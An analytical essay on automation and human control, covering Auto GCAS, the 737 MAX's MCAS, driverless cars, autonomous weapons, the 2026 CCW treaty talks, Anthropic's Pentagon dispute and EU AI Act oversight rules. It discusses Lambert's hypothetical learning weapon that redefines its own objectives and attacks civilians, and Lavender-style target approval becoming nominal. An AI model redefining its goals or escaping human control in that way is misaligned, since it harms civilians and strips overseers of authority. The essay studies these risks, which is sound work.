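Fighter pilots must still do most of their work in the aircraft, and they may have only seconds to save themselves. A tight turn can drain the blood from a pilot's head until he faints. Pilots can also lose their sense of which way is up, or watch a target for too long. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, 75 percent of deaths in F-16s come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

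The laboratory developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. As Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-collision software integrated into first F-35s seven years ahead of schedule* explains, the system prompts the pilot to act, takes over if he doesn't respond, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. On fighters, its only manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up. In Lambert's terms the system is automatic, because its designers specified the response in advance, though a Lockheed Martin representative quoted by Defence Blog called it "the leading edge of autonomy".

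The US Air Force Research Laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes one case in which a pilot from an allied country fainted during a training manoeuvre and the system rolled his F-16 upright. He later met the squadron that had tested the system. They met in an auditorium named after a squadron pilot who, according to Air Force Reserve Command, died along with a photographer in 2001 when their jet, which didn't have the system, hit the ground.

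The laboratory is counting its own successes, but its count is more believable than most claims of prevented accidents because Auto GCAS waits until the last instant to act. An aircraft that it recovers with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. The claim that it can prevent 98 percent of these crashes is less certain. If that is right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The figures for lost aircraft also disagree. AFRL attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions, whereas *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives 26 percent.

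The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* lists avoiding the ground as the design's third priority, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". If the system cannot verify its sensor data on the aircraft's attitude, it switches itself off, since it might otherwise fly a healthy aircraft into the ground. It intervenes only when a collision is imminent, because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Lyons, Ho and colleagues, who studied pilots' trust in the system, discuss a "nuisance budget", in effect a limit on needless interventions.

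Pilots also insisted on having final control. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, records that an early test team let them override the system at all times, until extensive testing and talks with other test pilots "changed that attitude". The version in service does have an override, according to Defence Blog. An override can be dangerous because a disoriented pilot may feel certain that he is flying level and fight the recovery that would save him.

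Taiwan's air force sought Auto GCAS after an F-16 hit a mountain in 2018. It still lacked the system in 2020 and 2022, when two more of its F-16 pilots blacked out and died, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). In December 2025 another pilot blacked out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's radio calls woke him. Installation is slow because the older jets have analogue flight controls. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the air force expects to finish by the end of 2028.

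Another loss, on 6 January 2026, probably shows more clearly that Auto GCAS cannot help a pilot when its data are bad. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, Captain Hsin Po-yi reported a fault in his mission computer that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. He never returned. Many people blamed the lack of Auto GCAS, but a former instructor told NOWnews that the system relies on data from the same computer, so it could not have acted. *F-16年初失事 監委：自動防撞地系統難助於導航系統故障* (林, 2026) reports that members of the Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, also thought it would hardly help when navigation fails. The Control Yuan instead faulted the air force's maintenance and risk management, according to Focus Taiwan's *Control Yuan orders Air Force to make changes after fatal F-16V crash* (2026).

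### The software that kept pushing the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. MCAS acted on bad data on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

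In 2019, Indonesia's accident investigator, the KNKT, published its final report on the Lion Air crash. A sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the MCAS software used only one such sensor at a time. MCAS pushed the nose down, paused when the captain used the trim switches on his control column, and could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed the controls to the first officer, who trimmed less, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

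| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS in its original form |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A predicted path that meets the terrain | A high reading from one sensor |
| Response to doubtful data | Switches itself off | Kept acting on the reading |
| How long it acts | Until the aircraft is on a safe path | Repeatedly, while the reading stayed high |
| How pilots could stop it for good | An override | Two switches that also cut off electric trim |

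The reliance on a single sensor mattered most, because MCAS had no second reading to check the first against. Repetition then made the error deadly. One nose-down push would have been alarming but manageable, but many could move the tail so far that pulling back on the control column no longer held the nose up. On older 737s, pulling back on the column also interrupted automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this feature while MCAS was active, so a pilot's natural reaction did not stop MCAS.

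The pilots had an override, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. On the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a crew with a third pilot in the cockpit turned off the electric trim and landed safely. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about three seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in a 2019 report that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. A pilot facing a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings needs longer to respond than one who sees only a moving trim wheel.

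The Ethiopian crew had learned about MCAS from a bulletin issued after the first crash, and they switched off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They turned the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high power. Their objection was reasonable, but an override that works only if pilots also control their speed perfectly in an emergency gives them less authority than it appears to.

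In 2020 the US Federal Aviation Administration kept MCAS but required changes to how it worked, so those changes are good evidence of what had gone wrong. The new software compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can never move the tail further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The agency also required simulator training.

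A machine's predictability protects people only if those who have to deal with it can predict what it will do. MCAS was also an automatic system in Lambert's terms. Its engineers could have stated exactly how it would respond to a false reading, so only the pilots were surprised.

### If the machine drives better

A machine that does nothing when in doubt is safe only while someone else is in control. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on an operator behind the wheel to deal with emergencies. The operator was looking at her phone. Auto GCAS is also designed to avoid false alarms,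 but a fighter pilot is normally busy flying, while Uber's operator had little to do except watch.

Driverless taxis have no such operator, and the best evidence about their safety comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims instead. Waymo publishes updated figures on its website.

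| Source | Miles without a driver | Baseline | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Human crash rates, adjusted for where the cars drove | 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Waymo employees |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | 25.3 million | Claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving | 92% fewer injury claims | Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re |
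| Waymo's website | 127 million, to September 2025 | Human crash rates, as in the first row | About 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries | Waymo |

These differences are large, and police records and insurance claims show differences in the same direction. However, serious crashes are rare, so the confidence interval for the 85 percent figure runs from 39 to 99 percent. Waymo was involved in every comparison, and chose where and when its cars drove. The baseline also includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, so a sober, careful driver already does better than average and would gain less by handing over the driving.

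These comparisons cannot establish the cars' death rate. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would produce only about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below 1.2. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver ran into a row of stopped vehicles, so the comparison also depends on whether one counts deaths caused by other drivers. The results provide little evidence about the safety of other companies' cars.

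If the serious-injury figures hold up, driverless cars would have 15 serious crashes a year in a city where human drivers would have 100, so keeping people at the wheel would mean 85 more. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effect of waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect. They found that allowing the cars when they are only slightly safer than people would usually save more lives over the following decades.

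Letting people steer can therefore cause deaths, and they have no strong reason to keep that control for its own sake. Most people drive to get somewhere, and a passenger who chooses the destination and can end the ride still achieves that purpose. Someone who loves driving can do it on a track without endangering pedestrians.

It is harder to say who can refuse a driverless car's decisions. Nobody can list its responses in advance, as railways could with interlocking, and a passenger who grabbed the wheel at the last second would probably make things worse. But people can accept a measured rate of harm without knowing every action beforehand, as they do with medicines, provided someone can withdraw the product when the rate rises. Regulators have that power over driverless cars. California used it in October 2023 to suspend the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo.

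A regulator can also correct software faults, which drivers cannot. A single fault may be present in thousands of cars at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. But the regulator has authority in name only if it sees just what the company chooses to report. California said that Cruise had withheld part of a video of the accident that led to the suspension.

### Where the danger goes

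In that accident, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the collision and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safest thing to do after a crash, but a human driver would very probably have known that someone was under the car.

A machine that reduces total harm may still increase it for some people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 40, 25 of them pedestrians. The city would save 60 lives a year, but five more pedestrians would die, and pedestrians had not agreed to trade their safety for the passengers'. The published results don't show this happening with Waymo, since Kusano and colleagues found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A regulator still needs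 separate figures for each group to notice such an increase.

Mine clearance can shift danger onto the people who trust the result. A machine that destroys 99 percent of the mines in a field of 500 leaves five. If villagers who had learned to avoid the field then start to plough it, far more people walk over the remaining mines than before. Deminers therefore usually follow the machine with detectors or dogs, which puts some people back in the field, though on much safer ground.

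People may have to enter dangerous places to maintain the machines that were supposed to keep them out. At Fukushima, workers in heavy protective clothing had to assemble the pipes that pushed the telescopic device towards the melted fuel. In August 2024 TEPCO stopped the first attempt because the pipes were in the wrong order. The next month the device's cameras failed, probably because of the radiation, and workers had to go back to replace them. Using the device was still worthwhile, since a short visit outside the reactor's containment is much safer than reaching for the fuel by hand, but a fair count of the radiation doses has to include those these workers received.

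People who must step in when a machine fails can also take the blame for failures over which they had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death, but the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly and had removed the second operator who used to share it.

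A fleet of driverless cars may need many people to step in at the same moment. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up. Taxis stood still at junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

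## Machines that decide to use force

A robot that surveys a wrecked reactor spares its operator a dose of radiation without exposing anyone else. An army that sends an armed machine instead of a platoon protects its own soldiers, but the people it attacks are no safer. They may be worse off if the army now attacks places where it would never have risked a platoon.

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, partly because its aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet, out of reach of many air defences. Human Rights Watch estimated in 2000 that the bombs had killed about 500 civilians. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived if the pilots had flown lower, and some of the worst mistakes, such as bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, came from bad information rather than height. But wherever flying lower would have helped a pilot tell a tractor from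 a tank, staying high protected the crew and put civilians at greater risk.

In his study for the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, Dominique Lambert predicts that people who cannot reach the attacker's soldiers will hide their own equipment near hospitals and homes and take revenge on the attacker's civilians. The Holy See's delegation in Geneva said in 2014 that a war does less political damage to a government when none of its own soldiers die. These are good reasons to worry about any weapon that keeps its user out of danger, including cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, but they don't show that it is worse for a machine to choose the target than for a person to choose it.

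Armies let machines decide to use force partly because the communication link may fail or operators may be too slow, the same reasons other users of remote machines have for delegating decisions. They also do it because one operator cannot steer fifty drones at once.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, its operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote operator makes the targeting decisions, and a weapon can be autonomous without using AI.

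In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by itself. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the agreed version depends on what a system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. He also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. A missile told only to attack tanks falls within the definition, but one that chooses among tanks in a particular formation picked out by people seems to fall outside it.

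Lambert's scheme depends instead on what people control while they use the weapon.

| Weapon | What it does | Type in Lambert's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| The American Reaper drone | A crew on the ground steers it and fires its missiles | Controlled |
| The Patriot air defence system in automatic mode | It fires at incoming missiles unless its crew stops it | Strongly supervised |
| The Israeli Harpy | It circles over an area and dives into any radar that matches its list | Weakly autonomous |
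| A drone that retrained itself in combat | It would attack by rules that no person had seen | Innovating |

No government has acknowledged using a weapon of the last kind. Drones that recognise targets with trained software are harder to classify. Such a drone can do only a few things, but nobody can list everything its software might mistake for a tank. If realistic tests show how often it makes mistakes, commanders know roughly what risk they are accepting. They don't know the risk when the drone is used in unfamiliar terrain or against a new disguise, so it then counts as innovating under the criterion of lost knowledge.

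Lambert's definition of a robot would exclude many of these weapons. He assumes that people can usually recover a physical robot after it has acted, so he does not count cruise missiles. A Harpy destroys itself when it hits a radar, and most of the attack drones in Ukraine also destroy themselves when they hit their targets. The definition would be better without the recovery condition, because none of his fears about a weapon depend on whether people can recover it.

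### Lambert's case for a ban

Lambert wants states to prohibit the development of innovating weapons. Such a weapon might redefine its own objectives, and if it had learned to maximise military gain, it might start to attack civilians. He thinks no responsible commander would take that risk. He answers the objection that a ban would hold back useful research by pointing out that engineers could still study innovating machines for civilian purposes.

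Lambert expects a ban on autonomous weapons to be hard to agree on, even if no sensible army wants them, because a swarm of them attacking from every side could overwhelm human defenders. A government that feared such an attack might stockpile autonomous weapons to deter it. He compares the result to the nuclear arms race, except that software improves faster and is easier to copy.

Lambert's fear that guilty people will blame a malfunction is also one of his reasons for opposing these weapons. A commander who wanted to hit a target near civilians could send a machine and have that excuse ready. Lambert sees something similar in anti-personnel mines, whose users intend to harm people but are far away when it happens.

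Lambert also thinks that autonomous weapons remove the chance of mercy. In an essay on the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell described an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. The soldier was a lawful target, so a machine that followed the law perfectly could have killed him. Lambert hopes that such acts of mercy can interrupt violence locally and make reconciliation easier later. An army could program its machines to spare half-dressed men who are running away, but somebody would have to think of that rule beforehand, and people often show mercy in situations that nobody planned for.

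The scope of the ban is less clear. Lambert first limits it to armed robots that nobody pilots or supervises and whose programming or learning escapes human control. He then extends it to innovating weapons "in all cases", which would include those whose operator can step in. He also writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects at all, which would rule out any autonomous weapon that attacks people, however predictable. His argument about mercy supports this broadest ban, but his argument about unpredictability supports only a ban on innovating weapons.

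Lambert does not base his case on the indignity of being killed by a machine, and he observes that a napalm attack by a low-flying pilot respects human dignity just as little. Others do argue from dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report and later essays that a machine reduces the people it targets to objects, and that they cannot appeal to its humanity. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified.

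Heyns's argument would also count against artillery, because nobody can appeal to a shell either. Asaro's argument handles artillery better, because a person at least decided that the place was worth shelling. But his objection is then about what the attacker failed to do, which is close to Lambert's view that the attack is no longer a fully human act. Lambert also comes close to the argument from dignity when he complains that a machine represents a person only as a set of numbers.

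### Could a machine fight more lawfully?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is clear that someone is an enemy. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about 10 percent said they had mistreated civilians or damaged property needlessly. Only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

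Arkin designed software called an "ethical governor", which checks each attack before a robot can fire. The software compares the proposed attack with prohibitions from the laws of war and blocks it if any applies. It also checks that the robot's orders require an attack. It then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians, and withholds fire if the expected harm is still out of proportion to the military gain.

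The governor can protect civilians only if the robot recognises them. Lambert mentions a fighter who is surrendering but still has a gun in his hand. Somebody also has to choose how many civilian deaths the software should treat as out of proportion to destroying a bridge. Lambert suspects that programmers will choose a utilitarian ethic because it is the easiest to calculate.

He grants that a well-programmed machine might not take revenge, but he is more troubled that people who prefer the machine have lost confidence in human beings. He would rather educate soldiers, and he compares a well-trained soldier to a fuse that can cut off the current of violence. There is some evidence that such training helps. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2011) on an American brigade in Iraq that had received training in battlefield ethics. The share of soldiers who said they had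 damaged private property unnecessarily was 13.6 percent before the training and 5 percent afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36 to 59 percent. The soldiers were reporting on themselves, and there was no untrained group for comparison, but the rate of the misconduct that Arkin cites is evidently not fixed.

Part of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 40 of every 1,000 attacks, 10 times out of anger and 30 times by mistake. A machine without anger avoids the 10, but it is safer overall only if its mistakes kill civilians in fewer than 40 of the 1,000 attacks. Researchers could show trained crews and the software the same recordings, including surrenders and children with toy guns, and compare their errors. They would also need independent counts of the dead from real battles, because an enemy will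 try to deceive the machine in ways that no test included. Nobody has published such a comparison, so Arkin has shown that machines would lack some human faults, but not that they would kill fewer civilians. He accepts something like this himself, since he has supported a moratorium until the machines are good enough.

To settle the question of mercy, one would need to know how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, and armies do not record this. A count of unlawful killings cannot settle it, because killing the man with the trousers would have been legal and so would not have been counted.

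### A crew that trusted its screen

The crew of a Patriot battery sees aircraft and missiles as symbols on a screen and can stop the system from firing at them. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in 2004. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the aircraft was flying towards the battery. The device on the Tornado that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The inquiry found that the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not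 just the threat from Iraq. The crew had learned in training to recognise threats in general, but not to spot false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not easily check with others. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

On 2 April Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. This arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and the coalition flew 41,000 sorties.

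A weapon that is rarely wrong can still be dangerous. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The share was this high because there were far more friendly aircraft than missiles in the sky. The same problem arises when a weapon searches a crowded city for a few fighters, and fighters are harder to tell from civilians than missiles are from aircraft.

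Patriot was under strong supervision in Lambert's sense, since engineers had written its software and the crew could refuse to fire. The crew also had more time than some air defence operators get, but they had no good reason to disbelieve the screen. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which will help only if they also have independent information and practice with false alarms. Patriot apparently hit all nine of the missiles it engaged, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the automatic mode should not exist.

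### What is known from recent wars

An autonomous attack can leave the same crater as a remotely piloted one. Anews notes that public information often does not show how much people were involved in a particular attack, so many claims about "killer robots" are hard to check.

Officials have confirmed that armies use AI to suggest targets. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked the suggestions. In March 2026 the command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that his forces were using AI tools in the war with Iran and that people made the final decisions about what to shoot. The Israeli army acknowledged in 2023 that a system called Gospel helps it produce targets quickly.

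How carefully people check these suggestions is much less certain. In 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said that a sample check had found it wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that an officer might spend 20 seconds on each name. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently.

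Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Under either account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon by any of the definitions above, because people approved the strikes. But if the officers' account is accurate, the authority of the people approving the strikes was close to nominal, and a treaty that regulates only autonomous weapons would not address that problem.

In Ukraine both sides use drones that finish an attack by themselves. The operator marks a target on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person still chooses the target, but nobody can call the drone back if a child then walks up to it.

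The evidence that drones have also found their own targets is weaker. The Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* in 2023 that its drones had done this on a small scale, but a manufacturer has an interest in saying so. A 2021 report by a UN panel of experts described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone used in Libya in 2020 as programmed to attack without a link to its operator. Based on this report, many newspapers said the drone had hunted people down autonomously, but the panel did not show that it had attacked without that link or killed anyone.

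### The Holy See and the treaty talks

The Holy See has supported a ban on autonomous weapons since states began discussing them in Geneva in 2014. Its representative, Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, told the states that year that compassion and insight cannot be programmed. He urged them to act before the weapons spread, as they had done with blinding lasers.

The Holy See's paper of April 2015, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation reprints, proposes a more exact rule. It would forbid any weapon that combines lethal force with a possible loss of effective human control, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. This rule reaches further than a ban on innovating weapons and, given the events of 2003, arguably covers Patriot. A paper of April 2016 adds that the risk depends on how well people know the place where a weapon operates, including who is there and what may happen. This usefully corrects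 Lambert's scheme, which would classify a Harpy the same way over open sea as over a city. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, the report affirms that the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgement so that users of these weapons obey those laws, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Campaigners had noticed the word "meaningful" disappearing from the debate. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

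Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should exercise control. France wanted further work on how far a system may change its own mission parameters, and the United States wanted further work on when a modified system needs a new legal review. Both matters are central to innovating weapons, so states have yet to settle the question that worried Lambert most.

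The remaining dispute was whether to turn the text into binding law. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, recorded 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the following August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the CCW's review conference in November.

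About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a treaty. Early on 21 November, after negotiating all night, the conference gave the experts two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

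According to the United Nations transcript, Russia opposes a treaty on the grounds that existing law is enough and that these weapons can reduce harm to civilians, as Arkin argues. Russia also wants each state to decide how to keep control. Türkiye said that the experts' work should not become a step towards binding rules. India asked for more time to deliberate and did not want to stigmatise a new technology. China was more cautious and called for a mandate that everyone could accept.

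Supporters do not all want the same thing either. Switzerland would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments, and South Africa, which wanted negotiations, warned against moving them outside the CCW. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists Ukraine among the states that supported a binding protocol or would accept one. Ukraine's defence depends heavily on drones, so the listing suggests that a state can want both these weapons and limits on them.

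The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, ban unpredictable ones, and restrict the rest. Its ban on unpredictable weapons is close to Lambert's ban on weapons that innovate. The ban on targeting people goes further, because it would apply even to a weapon that always did what its designers expected. A Harpy that attacks radars could remain legal under restrictions.

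Governments that want a treaty could leave the CCW and write one without the states that object, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That treaty led most countries to give up mines and made them disreputable even in some countries that never joined. But five members that border Russia have left it since late 2025 because they fear an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, because inspectors can count mines but an army could make a supervised drone autonomous with a software update. These difficulties are serious for a treaty but apply less to public rules about where and against whom armies may use such weapons, since survivors and investigators can see what a weapon has hit.

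### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

The United States does not forbid autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review.

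In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies to permit any lawful use. Anthropic, whose model Claude the Pentagon was already using, refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not limit what the armed forces may lawfully do.

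On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Amodei's objection is narrower than Lambert's, because it would no longer apply once the machines were reliable enough. The Pentagon also had a point about authority, because voters can elect and remove a government but not Anthropic's managers. But a company that understands how its product fails has good reason not to sell it for uses where failures kill people, and nobody was in a better position than Anthropic to say that Claude was not ready.

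The refusal did little to restrain the Pentagon, since OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The clause OpenAI published forbids using its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That adds little to the directive, because the directive leaves the Pentagon so much discretion. OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, which makes them difficult to build into a weapon. Congress could require by law that a person approve every lethal attack, and that rule would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

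## Principles for keeping decisions with people, and whether they work

A law requiring a person to approve every lethal attack would guarantee approval, but not real control over the decision. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, for example, had decided to fire. Most proposals for keeping decisions with people try to supplement approval with something else, such as time, knowledge, practice or a way to back out. Each addresses a different way of losing authority, and each has drawbacks.

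### Advice that people can refuse

Lambert would let machines advise people but not impose decisions on them, so that people do not become subordinate to machines. In the volume from the Caritas in Veritate Foundation, he asks who in a chain of command could oppose what a machine had "decided", and whether junior soldiers would have to obey a robot. He also wants strong supervision, but thinks it could be irresponsible to send out a machine whose learning nobody controlled, even under supervision, just as it could be with badly trained troops.

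People can refuse advice only if they have something else to go on. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) is about research teams that include AI agents, but its conditions for human approval would suit any office. The person who approves a recommendation must be able to see the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it to someone else. Without these powers, approval may become a formality. The paper also points out that whoever selects the options can shape a decision without having any right to make it. If software shows a benefits official only the word "refuse" and a confidence score, she has little left to decide.

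An office can test whether officials are free to reject the software's recommendations by asking one of them to reject twenty chosen at random. The office would track how each rejection is handled and correct the results before any claimant is harmed. If the official's manager queries eighteen of the rejections but never queries an acceptance, the recommendations are in effect binding. Letting officials refuse recommendations slows the work, because every reviewer needs the files and enough time to read them. Reviewers will also reject some recommendations that were right.

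Lambert ends his contribution with a ten-point ethical checklist for armed robots and "augmented" soldiers, whose bodies or minds an army has altered to improve their performance. Some points cover facts that someone can establish, such as whether the robots stay in their assigned zones and who is responsible for their actions. Others cover only whether "we" are aware of a danger, such as fascination with machines or the limits of algorithms, so an army can answer yes without changing anything. Lambert presents the list as a start, and an army could make it stricter by asking, for example, how often operators accepted a recommendation that testers knew to be wrong.

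### Article 14 and its critics

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns much of Lambert's first principle into law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that helps to decide on public benefits, rank job applicants or sort emergency patients. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Under another article, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with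 the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, including benefits and emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

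The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that such rules work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also thinks the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look respectable, since a government can buy doubtful software, assign an official to oversee it and call the arrangement safe. Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would review the case before an agency could go ahead.

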